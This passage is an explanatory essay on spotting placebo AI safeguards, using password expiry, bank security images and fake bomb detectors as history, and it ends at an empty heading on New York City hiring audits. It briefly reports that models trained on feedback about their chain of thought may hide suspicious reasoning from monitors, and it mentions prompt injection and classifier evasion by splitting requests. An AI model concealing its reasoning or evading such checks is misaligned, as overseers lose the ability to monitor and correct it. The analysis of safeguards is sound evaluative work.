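# Detecting placebo safety mitigations before they become standard practice in AI deployment

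## What a placebo mitigation is, and which safeguards AI deployers use

A mitigation is a measure meant to make a specified harm less likely or less severe. A placebo mitigation is one that people believe works although it has no meaningful effect on that harm. The name comes from medicine, where a placebo is a pill or procedure without an active ingredient. A well-known example from computer security is the rule that employees must change their passwords every few months.

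Companies and public bodies now apply many safeguards to AI systems at once. Some protect chatbot users, while others restrain AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few governments have begun to write such measures into law, so it is important to know which ones work.

### Harm with the measure and harm without it

To judge a mitigation, an evaluator needs to know how often the harm occurs with the mitigation and how often it would occur without it. If the rate is no lower with the mitigation, the mitigation protects nobody from that harm.

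In an invented example, a company's chatbot answers questions about medicines and sometimes gives a wrong dose, so the company adds a warning that tells users to check with a pharmacist. In 95% of conversations with the warning, the user does not take a wrong dose. The rate is also 95% in comparable conversations without the warning, so the warning has prevented no harm. A manager who looked only at the conversations with the warning could easily present the 95% figure as proof that it works.

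The figure of 95% fits any verdict at all, depending on what happens in the conversations without the warning:

| Safe with the warning | Safe without it | Change in harmful conversations per 10,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | none | Placebo |
| 95% | 94.5% | 50 fewer | Weak but real |
| 95% | 97% | 200 more | Backfire |
| 95% | nobody measured it | unknown | Untested |

People often confuse these cases, and the confusion leads to bad decisions in both directions. Take the weak warning, which prevents 50 harmful conversations and leaves 500. A critic might call it useless, yet a cheap measure with a small effect can be worth keeping, because developers rarely rely on one safeguard alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, describe the usual strategy, defence in depth, in which several safeguards stand one behind another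 so that a later one may catch what an earlier one lets through. Suppose that three filters each let through 30% of dangerous requests and that their failures are independent. Then 2.7% of dangerous requests pass all three. A weak fourth filter that stops one in ten of the remainder brings the figure down to about 2.4%. A placebo in fourth place leaves it at 2.7% and makes the list of protections longer. (Independence is a generous assumption. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which attackers defeated layered safeguards by designing an attack for each layer.)

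"Untested" describes what people know about a mitigation, which may still be excellent. A critic who calls an untested mitigation a placebo has judged it without a comparison, just as the manager did.

A mitigation backfires when it increases harm, either directly or by displacing something better. Displacement would occur if the company in the example dismissed its human reviewers because the warning seemed to be enough. Training a model on feedback about its reasoning may cause harm directly. Some models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can monitor it for signs of trouble. Bengio and colleagues report that when developers also train a model on feedback about this reasoning, the model may come to conceal suspicious reasoning while still producing the undesired outputs. The training would then have made the monitoring less effective.

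A mitigation can also stop working over time. A filter may block most attacks in the month of its release and few of them a year later, once attackers have found wording that gets past it. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends continued tracking after deployment in its technical report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). More capable AI agents could also make safeguards less effective. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers it an open question whether today's safeguards will hold once agents can understand and plan around them. A verdict on a safeguard therefore needs to specify the date, harm and group of users it applies to, since a filter that protects curious teenagers may do nothing against a determined criminal.

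Placebo mitigations differ from medical placebos in two ways. First, believing in a sugar pill may reduce a patient's pain, which is part of what the patient wanted, but believing in a useless safeguard does not reduce data leaks or theft. It usually makes people less careful: users check less, managers postpone other protections, and regulators turn to other problems. A dummy security camera may deter thieves who think it is real, but then a comparison of thefts with and without the camera would show the drop, so the camera is not a placebo under the definition used here. Second, a doctor who runs a drug trial knows that the placebo pill is inert, whereas the company that installs a placebo mitigation usually believes in it as much as its customers do.

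### The main safeguards

Safety training changes the model itself. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and refusals, and use ratings from people or other AI systems to make well-rated behaviour more common. The Frontier Model Forum warns that current methods alter surface behaviour but leave the underlying capabilities in place, so further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the safety training.

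A deployer can give the model written instructions, such as an order not to recommend doses, in a text that it receives before the user's message, often called a system prompt. Changing these instructions takes minutes, but the model may not follow them. An attacker can also plant competing instructions in a message or in a web page that the model reads, which is called prompt injection.

Classifiers are separate programs, often language models, that score each request or answer for dangerous content. The deployer sets a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. Attackers try to evade classifiers by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking steps or by spreading the steps across several accounts.

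With human approval, an agent pauses before actions such as running code or buying something, and continues only if a person consents. The protection depends on that person's attention, and people who see many approval prompts may stop reading them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) adds that people tend to trust a system's output more than it deserves, which is called automation bias, and that some decisions happen too fast for anyone to review.

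Notices to users are the banners and pop-ups that warn of errors or remind people that they are talking to a machine. In its July *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, observes that users often treat confident language as a sign of reliability. Notices that warn of errors have to overcome this habit.

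Content labels mark text, images, video or sound as AI-generated. A label may be a watermark, which is a faint pattern in the pixels, audio or word choice, or a record stored in the file. According to Bengio and colleagues, fairly simple editing can remove or forge many of these marks. Even a label that survives reduces deception only if people notice it and change their minds.

In post-release monitoring, staff or automated systems search usage records for signs of abuse, including patterns that a filter misses when it checks one message at a time. The deployer can then close accounts, repair other safeguards or alert the authorities. Because much of this work follows a first harmful exchange, it does more to limit repeated abuse than to prevent the first case. It also reduces users' privacy.

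Developers also remove dangerous material from training data, check the identity of users who want access to sensitive capabilities, and run agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments where a mistake can do little damage.

### How to read the basic measures

Evaluations of classifiers usually report two error rates. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that a safeguard lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks. Suppose, in another invented example, that a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier with a miss rate of 10% blocks 90 of the dangerous requests and lets 10 through. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also blocks 999 harmless requests, so only about one in twelve of the 1,089 blocked requests is dangerous. When dangerous requests are rare, a classifier with a low false alarm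 rate can still annoy many customers.

The deployer can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. A stricter threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones, a conflict the Frontier Model Forum treats as inherent in detection systems. Neither rate therefore means much alone. For example, a filter that blocks 60% of all requests at random has a miss rate of 40%, so its maker could truthfully advertise that it stops most dangerous requests. But its false alarm rate is 60%. It blocks dangerous and harmless requests equally often, so it cannot tell them apart, and a user who keeps trying will soon get through.

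Two good error rates do not show that harm has fallen, because someone whose request the classifier blocks may rephrase it or find the same information with a search engine. To measure the effect of blocking, an evaluator needs a control group of otherwise similar people, accounts or sessions that do not get the mitigation. If the company in the earlier example showed its warning only in conversations that already looked risky, those conversations might go wrong more often than the rest even if the warning helped. Assigning the warning at random removes this problem, apart from differences that arise by chance.

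A confidence interval expresses how much chance could matter. It is a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Let *p₀* be the share of harmful conversations without the warning, *p₁* the share with it, and *n* the number of conversations in each group. For large groups, the usual approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

(*p₀* − *p₁*) ± 1.96 × √[ *p₀*(1 − *p₀*)/*n* + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n* ]

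If analysts repeated a study many times and calculated the interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. If each group has 10,000 conversations, 500 of them harmful, the observed difference is zero and the interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.6 percentage points. The weak warning in the table lowers harm by 0.5 points, which is inside that range, so an analyst couldn't tell from this study whether a warning is a placebo or prevents one harmful conversation in eleven. With 100,000 conversations in each group and the same share harmful, the interval shrinks to about ±0.2 points, and the analyst can rule out the weak effect.

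A finding of "no difference" therefore supports calling a mitigation a placebo only if the confidence interval excludes any effect worth having. Evaluators should decide how large an effect is worth having before they see the results, based on the costs and stakes. If the interval is wide enough to include such an effect, it is not yet known whether the mitigation works.

### How much is known about real-world effects

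The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest assessment of the evidence. More than 100 experts help to produce it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues find that prompt injection attacks had become somewhat less successful against newer models in laboratory tests, although attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

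They are much less sure about protection in actual use, writing that "it is often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms" and that effectiveness varies over time and between applications. One reason they give is that models and products change so fast that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions and to collect data systematically. Another is a shortage of shared metrics. They also cite evidence directly relevant to placebos from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It examined 20 organisations that had reported on how they manage AI risks and found that few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

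The full report of February 2026 reaches much the same conclusion. Bengio and colleagues name the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across diverse real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers, and they note that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. They also call content filters a very effective way to reduce accidental harm and misuse. These judgements can both be true if filters do well on the cases researchers give them while their effect on the harm people actually suffer remains unmeasured. Bengio and colleagues work mainly from published research, so some developers may also know more about their own safeguards than outsiders do.

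The report covers evidence from before December 2025, but a later assessment by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is no more reassuring. The panel counts dozens of governance instruments already in use and finds that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". These include corporate policies and national rules as well as technical safeguards, so the finding is more about what institutions ask for than about whether a given filter works.

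According to these assessments, many AI safeguards are untested for their effect on harm in real use, but none shows that they are placebos. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

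## Security controls that spread before anyone tested them

Computer security faced the same dilemma in the 1980s, and its rule-makers acted early. In 1985 the US government told its agencies to make people change their passwords at least once a year. Researchers did not measure the effect of forced changes until 2010, and federal guidelines prohibited the practice in 2025. In the meantime, banks and armies adopted other untested protections, including the two described below.

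### Where the password rules came from

Brand and Makey (1985), in the *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline*, reasoned that each use of a password gives someone a chance to see or steal it, so the risk grows with the password's age. They recommended a maximum lifetime of one year, as a precaution against thefts that nobody had noticed. They also calculated the risk from guessing. If *L* is the password's lifetime, *R* the number of guesses an attacker can make per unit of time and *S* the number of possible passwords, the attacker finds the password within its lifetime with probability:

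*P* = (*L* × *R*) / *S*

On the network in Brand and Makey's example, an attacker could make 8.5 guesses a minute, or about 2.2 million in six months. To keep the chance of a correct guess at one in a million, the system needs about 2.2 trillion possible passwords, which takes nine random letters. Nine letters are still enough if the password lasts a year. Adding a letter divides the chance of a correct guess by 26, while halving the lifetime only halves it. Brand and Makey noted that the lifetime was not the critical factor in this example, provided that people changed their passwords at least once a year.

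The formula also overstates the benefit of expiry because it gives the risk per password, not per year. An attacker who fails to guess the first password in six months can try to guess its successor in the next six. Over the year, the two halved risks add up to almost the original risk.

Brand and Makey wanted computers to generate all passwords. A few weeks later, on 30 May 1985, the National Bureau of Standards, in *Password Usage* (1985), set the same one-year limit for systems that let people choose their own. The standard applied to every federal department and agency that used passwords. The Bureau argued that if a new password is "totally independent" of the old one, the continuing risk from a stolen password falls to zero. A thief who can work out the new password from the old one has lost very little, but the Bureau asked systems to check only that the two were not identical.

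The Bureau also discouraged passwords made only of letters, because people tend to choose names and common words. It had held a workshop on a draft in 1980 and invited public comment in 1981. The Bureau mentions no trial with users in its account of this work.

The Bureau later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in 2004 NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* gave rules about characters much wider influence. An appendix measures password strength in bits, with each extra bit doubling the number of guesses an attacker needs. NIST estimated that an eight-character password chosen by a user has 18 bits. It added six bits, or 64 times as many guesses, if the system rejects common words, and another six if the system also requires capital letters and symbols.

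In the same appendix, NIST predicted that people would meet such a demand in the simplest way, by putting a capital at the start, adding punctuation at the end or replacing an "s" with a dollar sign. An attacker who knows these habits doesn't need 64 times as many guesses. If most people used one of four equally common patterns, four times as many would be enough, which adds two bits. NIST called its figures a very rough rule of thumb and admitted it had little data on the passwords people choose under particular rules.

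Bill Burr, who wrote the appendix, explained this gap in a *Wall Street Journal* interview, *The Man Who Wrote Those Password Rules Has a New Tip* (2017). He had asked NIST's computer administrators to show him real passwords on their network, but they refused on privacy grounds. Under pressure to publish quickly, he relied heavily on a white paper from the mid-1980s.

Burr's appendix does not contain the 90-day password-change rule, although journalists often trace the rule to it, as Reilly (2017) did in *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*. In the appendix's worked examples, people change their passwords every two or ten years. The 90-day interval appears in other official requirements, including an undated US Defense Department control on STIG Viewer, a website that reproduces military security requirements.

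### The first test of forced changes

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, investigated how often someone who knows an old password can work out a later one. Their university, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, made people change passwords every three months and required at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a special character. The researchers obtained 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts. A hash is a scrambled password that nobody can directly reverse, but an attacker can scramble a guess and check whether the result matches. The researchers recovered 31,075 passwords by guessing, then studied the 7,752 accounts for which they had at least one earlier password to start from.

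They listed small changes that people make to their passwords, such as raising a digit by one ("tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2"), adding another exclamation mark or moving a number from the end to the front. A program learned from four-fifths of the accounts which changes to try first, then attacked the remaining fifth. The researchers rotated the groups so that each account served as a target.

Given one old password, the program found a later one in 41% of accounts, taking under three seconds of computing on average for each success. This was an offline attack, where the attacker has a copy of the hash or of a file locked with the password and can guess without limit. A login page usually locks the account after a few wrong guesses. In that setting, trying a short list of changes to the old password broke 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average, and 13% within a strict limit of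 five. Among people who had made such a change before, the offline success rate rose to 63%.

The 41% probably overstates the problem for the university as a whole, because the researchers left out accounts whose passwords they could not crack. If none of those accounts were vulnerable, the rate would be about 31% of the original 10,374. Even among the accounts they studied, the attack failed in 59%, so a forced change would have locked out a thief using this method more often than not. On this evidence, expiry offers some protection against an intruder who comes back later with an old password, but none against one who takes everything on the first day, as even its defenders conceded.

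Zhang and colleagues had no comparable passwords from a system that did not force changes, so they could not tell whether the rule had led people to choose weaker passwords in the first place.

The study needed only two computers. Neither was available full time, and the second arrived only in January 2010, nine months before publication. Access to passwords was harder to get. The university supplied hashes without account names, and the researchers kept them on two isolated machines. NIST could have tried a similar arrangement in 2004, when it already knew that administrators cracked their own users' passwords as a security check. A study then would have required some months of staff time and a confidentiality agreement. The first test came 25 years after the 1985 standard.

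### A small benefit and a possible backfire

Five years later, Sonia Chiasson and Paul van Oorschot calculated how much expiry could help at best, in *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies* (2015). Their method can be illustrated with passwords that are completely random, so that the old one gives no clue to the new one. Let *c* be the share of all possible passwords that an attacker can try in a year. If the password never changes, the attacker finds it with probability *c*. If the user goes through *k* passwords during the year, for equal lengths of time, the probability is:

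1 − (1 − *c*/*k*)ᵏ

An attacker who can try every possible password in a year is certain to guess one that never changes. Quarterly changes reduce the chance of success to 68%, and even more frequent changes can't bring it below 63%. For an attacker who can try only 1% of the possible passwords in a year, quarterly changes lower the chance from 1% to about 0.996%, which saves roughly four accounts in every 100,000. Chiasson and van Oorschot concluded that the benefit is relatively minor at best and questionable once an organisation counts the costs.

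Real passwords are not random, and forced changes may make them worse. Someone who has to invent and memorise a new password every three months can save effort by editing the old one. Anne Adams and Angela Sasse documented this habit in 1999. Half of their 139 questionnaire respondents, according to Zhang and colleagues, linked their passwords through a common element, and some used sequences such as name1, name2 and name3. Security researchers at University College London point out on their blog, Bentham's Gaze, that this evidence was available before Burr wrote his appendix.

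In its FAQ, NIST describes two ways the rule can backfire. It can give an organisation false confidence that changing a stolen password has solved the problem, when attackers can try the same common edits that users make. It can also give people less reason to choose a strong password, because they know it will soon expire.

The character rules may make this worse. When Zhang and colleagues sorted accounts by estimated password strength, attacks succeeded against 54% of the weakest fifth, 22% of the next fifth, and 40% to 44% of each of the three strongest fifths. The researchers suggested that people who have worked hard on one complicated password edit it because they don't want to create another, but said this explanation needed further tests.

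These studies examined passwords and did not compare break-ins with and without forced password changes, so they cannot show whether the rule increases harm overall. The best-supported conclusion is that forced changes help slightly against some attackers, burden users considerably, and may well backfire.

### From "should not" to "shall not"

In 2015 CESG, then the British government's authority on information security, advised against regular password expiry because the usual argument for it ignored the burden on users. NIST followed in June 2017, replacing Burr's guidance. *Special Publication 800-63B* (2017) said that organisations "should not" require periodic changes or mixtures of character types, and should force a change only if there is evidence that someone has obtained the password. Burr told the *Journal* that summer, "Much of what I did I now regret."

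NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* define "should not" as discouraged but not prohibited, so organisations could keep the old password rules and still comply. A writer in the trade magazine VACB Community Banker (2019) told bankers not to celebrate yet, since the new text on expiry and complexity was only a recommendation. During consultation on the next edition, Hickford (2024) told NIST in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration* that many security professionals still believed the agency recommended expiry.

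The 2025 edition of NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* removed the option of imposing periodic password changes or rules about character types, which organisations now "shall not" do. This came forty years after the first federal password standard and fifteen years after the first test. Organisations must require at least 15 characters when a password is the only protection, and compare each new password with a list of common or stolen ones. The guidelines govern federal systems, and others may follow them voluntarily.

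Some organisations outside NIST's authority still set expiry rules:

- The payment card industry's data security standard, in version 4.0.1 (2024), requires a change every 90 days on accounts that only a password protects, unless the organisation continuously analyses the security of those accounts.
- The Center for Internet Security, or CIS, recommends a change after suspicious events and a one-year expiry as a "backstop". Where a password is the only protection, it also asks for at least one character that is not a letter.
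- The city government of Washington, DC, lets administrators set a timetable for changes according to risk, under OCTO's *Password Management Policy*. OCTO, the city's technology office, also requires digits and capital letters.

Requiring a new password every year is easier to defend than requiring one every quarter. It takes users a quarter of the effort, and it may end a few unnoticed intrusions. Zhang and colleagues tested a three-month rule, so their rates may not apply to people who choose a new password once a year.

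### Personal security images at banks

Phishing sites imitate a trusted website to collect passwords. In 2005 Bank of America began to introduce a protection against them called SiteKey. Each customer picked a picture, and the bank displayed it at every login before the customer typed a password. The bank expected that a fake site would be unable to show the right picture, and that customers who saw the wrong picture or none would stop logging in.

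Other banks adopted similar images. In October 2005 US banking regulators had told banks that a password alone was inadequate for high-risk transactions. Images were one of the cheaper ways to add something to the login page, though the regulators did not prescribe them.

The protection works only if customers notice that the picture is missing and refuse to continue. Stuart Schechter, Rachna Dhamija, Andy Ozment and Ian Fischer tested this in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007). They recruited 67 bank customers to do ordinary online banking tasks in a laboratory, and at one point replaced the picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature. Of the 25 participants who used their own accounts and whose responses the researchers could analyse, 23 typed in their passwords anyway.

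The sample is small, and a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 75% to 98%. People may also feel safer in a university laboratory than at home. Joel Lee, Lujo Bauer and Michelle Mazurek later ran a larger online study, *The Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking* (2015), with 482 participants. When they removed the image and its caption, 73% still entered their passwords. The images might therefore have protected a minority of customers. The 27% who stopped is an upper limit, because some of them might have distrusted a fake site even if they had never had an image.

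The first test of SiteKey came about two years after its launch, a short delay compared with that for passwords. The test required a laboratory, a modified web page and several dozen paid volunteers, a trivial expense for a bank about to change the login page for millions of customers. Bank of America nevertheless kept SiteKey until 2015.

### Bomb detectors with no working parts

The ADE 651 was a metal antenna on a swivelling handle, with no power source. Its British seller, James McCormick, claimed that the antenna would turn towards explosives, even at long range, but it moved when the operator's hand tilted slightly, as a dowsing rod does. Rod Nordland reported in the *New York Times* in November 2009 that Iraq had bought more than 1,500 of them, at $16,500 to $60,000 each, and that police at checkpoints normally used them in place of physical inspections of vehicles. The device therefore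 did harm by replacing searches by hand, which can find bombs.

Thailand's army and police bought a similar British product, the GT200. Thai scientists tested it in February 2010, after bombs had gone undetected and critics had pressed for a test. In each of 20 trials, they hid explosive in one of four containers and a GT200 operator tried to find it. The test was double-blind, so neither the operator nor anyone else present knew which container held the explosive. The operators chose correctly four times, compared with an average of five for random guessing.

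Twenty trials are enough to rule out a good detector, because even a device that picked the right container half the time would get four or fewer right in less than one such test in a hundred. The test required a sample of explosive, four containers, a way to choose among them at random and perhaps a day's work, so it would have cost far less than a single detector.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, had run a double-blind test of the MOLE by 2002, several years before Iraq bought a closely related fake bomb detector, the ADE 651. The MOLE did no better than chance. Britain banned exports of the ADE 651 to Iraq and Afghanistan in January 2010, and a London court sentenced its seller, James McCormick, to ten years in prison for fraud in 2013. Iraqi police kept using the device at checkpoints until July 2016, when the prime minister ordered its withdrawal after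 a truck bomb killed about 300 people in Baghdad.

McCormick was a fraudster, whereas NIST and the banks acted in good faith, but this made little difference to the people relying on their measures. The police officer with the antenna and the employee with the new password were both sure they were following a sound procedure.

### Warning signs

The three cases share several features that an evaluator could have noticed at the start. These features can help evaluators decide which measures to test first, but they do not prove that a measure is a placebo. NIST had as little data for its 2004 check against common words as for its character rule, yet the check has survived, and the 2025 edition requires a version of it.

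- The protection depends on one step that nobody has observed. The Bureau assumed that people would choose unrelated passwords, the banks assumed that customers would stop when the picture was missing, and the armies assumed that the antenna responded to explosives.
- An inspector can confirm that the measure is in place but not that it works. An auditor can read a 90-day setting off a screen in seconds, and anyone can see that a checkpoint has a detector.
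- Failures are hard to trace back to the measure. A break-in with a guessed password looks much like any other break-in, and a customer who gives a password to a fake site may never learn how the thief got it. When the ADE 651 missed a bomb, its defenders could blame a badly trained operator.
- The people who choose the measure bear little of its cost. Security managers set the expiry date, and thousands of employees had to think of new passwords. Senior officials bought the detectors, and the people at the checkpoints were in danger when they failed.
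- Its supporters cite other adopters or an official document when someone asks for evidence. Burr relied on a paper from the 1980s, and companies then relied on Burr.
- A cheap test is available, but those in charge have not run it or looked for earlier results. Two computers, a few dozen volunteers and four containers were enough to expose the weaknesses in these three cases.

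## How untested safeguards become standard

The security managers who copied NIST's password rules had no evidence that the rules worked, but copying them was reasonable. A small company could not study thousands of stolen or guessed passwords, and a manager who ignored federal guidance would have had to defend that decision after a break-in. Companies that deploy AI now face similar pressures.

### Copying other organisations

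*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field alike. In the coercive process, a government or a powerful customer demands a practice. In the mimetic process, organisations that are unsure what to do copy others that seem successful. In the normative process, professionals with similar training bring the same habits to each employer. A hospital might therefore add human approval to its AI system because a regulator requires it, because a more famous hospital has it, or because the new risk manager used it in an earlier job. In each case, the hospital could add the approval step without learning whether it prevents mistakes.

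Haunschild (1996), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, tested how uncertainty affects copying by examining how buyers in 539 company acquisitions between 1988 and 1993 chose an investment bank to advise them. Buyers copied common choices and the choices of certain kinds of company. They also copied choices that seemed to have turned out well for others, but only when the outcomes were very conspicuous. When uncertainty was greater, they relied more on what was common, but no more on what had turned out well.

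Choosing a bank differs from choosing a safeguard, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a safeguard's results are even harder to see than an acquisition's, because nobody can point to the fraud or the wrong dose that a filter prevented. A company can easily find out how many of its competitors have a filter, though.

### A market where nobody knows what works

A used-car dealer usually knows which cars are bad, while the buyer doesn't. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, argued that security products differ from used cars because the seller is ignorant too. Suppose that an attack would cost a company *C* and happens with probability *p*. A product reduces the cost by a share *S* and the probability by a share *s*. Its expected benefit is:

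*b* = *C* × *p* × (*S* + *s* − *S* × *s*)

If an attack would cost $1 million and has a 10% chance of happening, a product that halves the probability and cuts the cost by a fifth is worth $60,000. But usually neither the buyer nor the seller knows how much the product reduces the probability or the cost. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but cannot easily find out how many burglaries it prevents. Hiring a burglar to test it would reveal little about the next burglar, who may use another method.

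Grigg relied mostly on anecdotes. Two years later, *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on Grigg's blog Financial Cryptography, discussed a survey commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA. Nearly every company surveyed rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. This suggests that buyers know little, but the post acknowledged that the survey does not show whether sellers know more.

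AI developers probably know more than a maker of burglar alarms. They can send thousands of dangerous requests to a classifier in an afternoon, and they don't have to publish the results. But a low miss rate in such a test does not give them *S* or *s*, because blocked users may find another way.

### Protection from blame

An incident harms a company beyond the direct damage. Customers may leave, journalists may investigate, and competitors may advertise a protection the company lacked. Grigg argued that companies often fear this blame more than the damage itself, so they buy whatever their competitors have.

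In his example, three companies each start with a different security product. Each can blame the others for lacking its product, so each gains by buying the other two. If the three products together cost less than being blamed would, every company ends up with all three, even if none of them works. After that, no company wants to be the first to drop one. The companies also have a reason to ridicule a new and better product, since they would all have to pay for it if it caught on.

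A company can save money by buying a placebo safeguard. Suppose a chatbot filter costs $50,000 a year and prevents nothing. Each year there is a 2% chance of a serious incident, with or without the filter. If the company lacks the usual filter when an incident happens, lawsuits and cancelled contracts cost it an extra $5 million. The filter therefore saves an expected $100,000 a year, twice its price. The company also has a reason not to test the filter, because a bad result would weaken its defence in court.

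Removing a measure is harder still if, as the security researcher Cormac Herley argues, nobody can ever prove that a measure is unnecessary.

### How lists feed other lists

Auditors, insurers and regulators need to judge companies whose systems they cannot fully examine, and a list of common measures is a convenient way to do it. Grigg described the resulting cycle, in which companies keep their security methods secret, regulators collect the methods into a framework, and the companies receive it back as official advice. A company may then be required to follow what began as its own guess. Another post on Financial Cryptography (2009) argued that "best practices" last so long because no test exists that could correct them.

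AI already has long lists. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents, including government guidance, academic papers and proposed laws. They sorted them as follows:

| Category | Mitigations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operational processes, such as testing and monitoring | 295 | 36% |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% |
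| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% |
| Technical and security measures | 101 | 12% |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% |

Saeri and colleagues did not evaluate whether these measures work, and they list this among the study's limitations. A reader who overlooks it could assume that the catalogued proposals are known to be effective. Testing and auditing was the most common type, with 127 entries.

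Many of the catalogue's 831 entries do not specify the risk they are meant to reduce, and four of its 13 source documents link none of their measures to risks. Such measures are almost impossible to test because an evaluator cannot tell which harm to count. How often a measure appears is not much of a guide either, since a NIST document and a British government paper supplied 373 of the entries. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier version of the catalogue from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, warned that frequency does not show importance or adoption, and that a company could call almost any action on AI risk "risk management".

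The catalogue is useful for finding measures to test. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that regulators use its categories to turn general duties into precise criteria, and that auditors use them to divide up their work. If they do so before anyone has tested the measures, the catalogue could become part of the circle that Grigg described.

### What AI companies promise about their own safeguards

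Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle their models' most severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

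The companies promised little proof that their safeguards against misuse work. None set a measurable target, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Anthropic and Meta committed to stress tests, though Meta did so only for models it was not considering for external release. Amazon and Microsoft said they would re-evaluate models with safeguards in place. But no company showed that its safeguards would be enough to meet its own thresholds. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described a process for outsiders to verify the safeguards, and both left it optional.

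Some frameworks also tie a company's safeguards to those of its competitors. In its framework, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. The argument is sensible for one company, but if every company accepts it, each can cite the others as a reason to weaken its own safeguards.

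Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company that tests thoroughly without promising to do so would score badly. Written commitments matter more now that they have legal force. California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine could discourage developers from making precise promises, and from dropping a measure they have put in writing even if it has turned out to be useless.

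### Safeguards in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Providers must test these systems, but the Act does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers have to catch. A company could appoint a trained overseer and install a stop button without checking whether that person ever notices a mistake. SiteKey, a security feature for online banking, similarly assumed that customers would notice when the image they had chosen was missing from the login page.

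A code of practice from July 2025 covers the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that do must give the AI Office a safety framework. The code comes closer to requiring evidence that safeguards work, because safeguards must be sufficiently robust against attacks, but developers largely define what is sufficient.

### Certificates and insurance for AI agents

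Private certification is moving faster. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and linked it to insurance. In August 2026, Lovable became the first coding-agent platform to earn the certificate, which comes with underwriting from the Lloyd's insurance market (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*). Lovable was aiming at corporate purchasing departments. In October, the American accountants' body AICPA joined AIUC to offer a certification of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A month later, the insurer Cowbell launched a separate liability policy for small and medium-sized companies that use AI agents, which Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, linked to the spread of AI exclusions in standard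 business policies.

In the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, representatives of AIUC and the audit firm Schellman distinguished three types of evidence: simulated attacks on the agent, reviews of technical controls in the code, and written policies. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a separate audit of a company's governance, policies and processes. Several of the requirements in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a consultancy's guide, call mainly for documents. The evidence differs greatly in what it can prove:

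| Required control | Typical evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | Results of thousands of simulated attacks | Whether attackers with new methods succeed |
| Technical controls | Review of the code | Whether the controls reduce harm |
| Acceptable-use policy | The policy and signs that it is in force | Whether people behave differently because of it |
| Checks on AI suppliers | A written procedure | Whether the checks would detect an unsafe supplier |
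| Regular internal reviews | Records and approvals | Whether reviewers find serious faults |

The economist Michael Spence's work on education, which Grigg drew on, helps explain why the first row is the most informative. Spence showed that a qualification separates good candidates from bad ones only if the good ones can earn it more easily. A well-protected agent will pass thousands of simulated attacks more easily than a weak one. But a careless company can write an acceptable-use policy as easily as a careful one, so having a policy is little evidence that a company is careful.

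The link to insurance could improve the standard over time. An insurer that pays for failures wants to know which controls prevent them, and it may eventually learn this from its claims records. But those records will take years to accumulate, and they will omit harms for which nobody makes a claim.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

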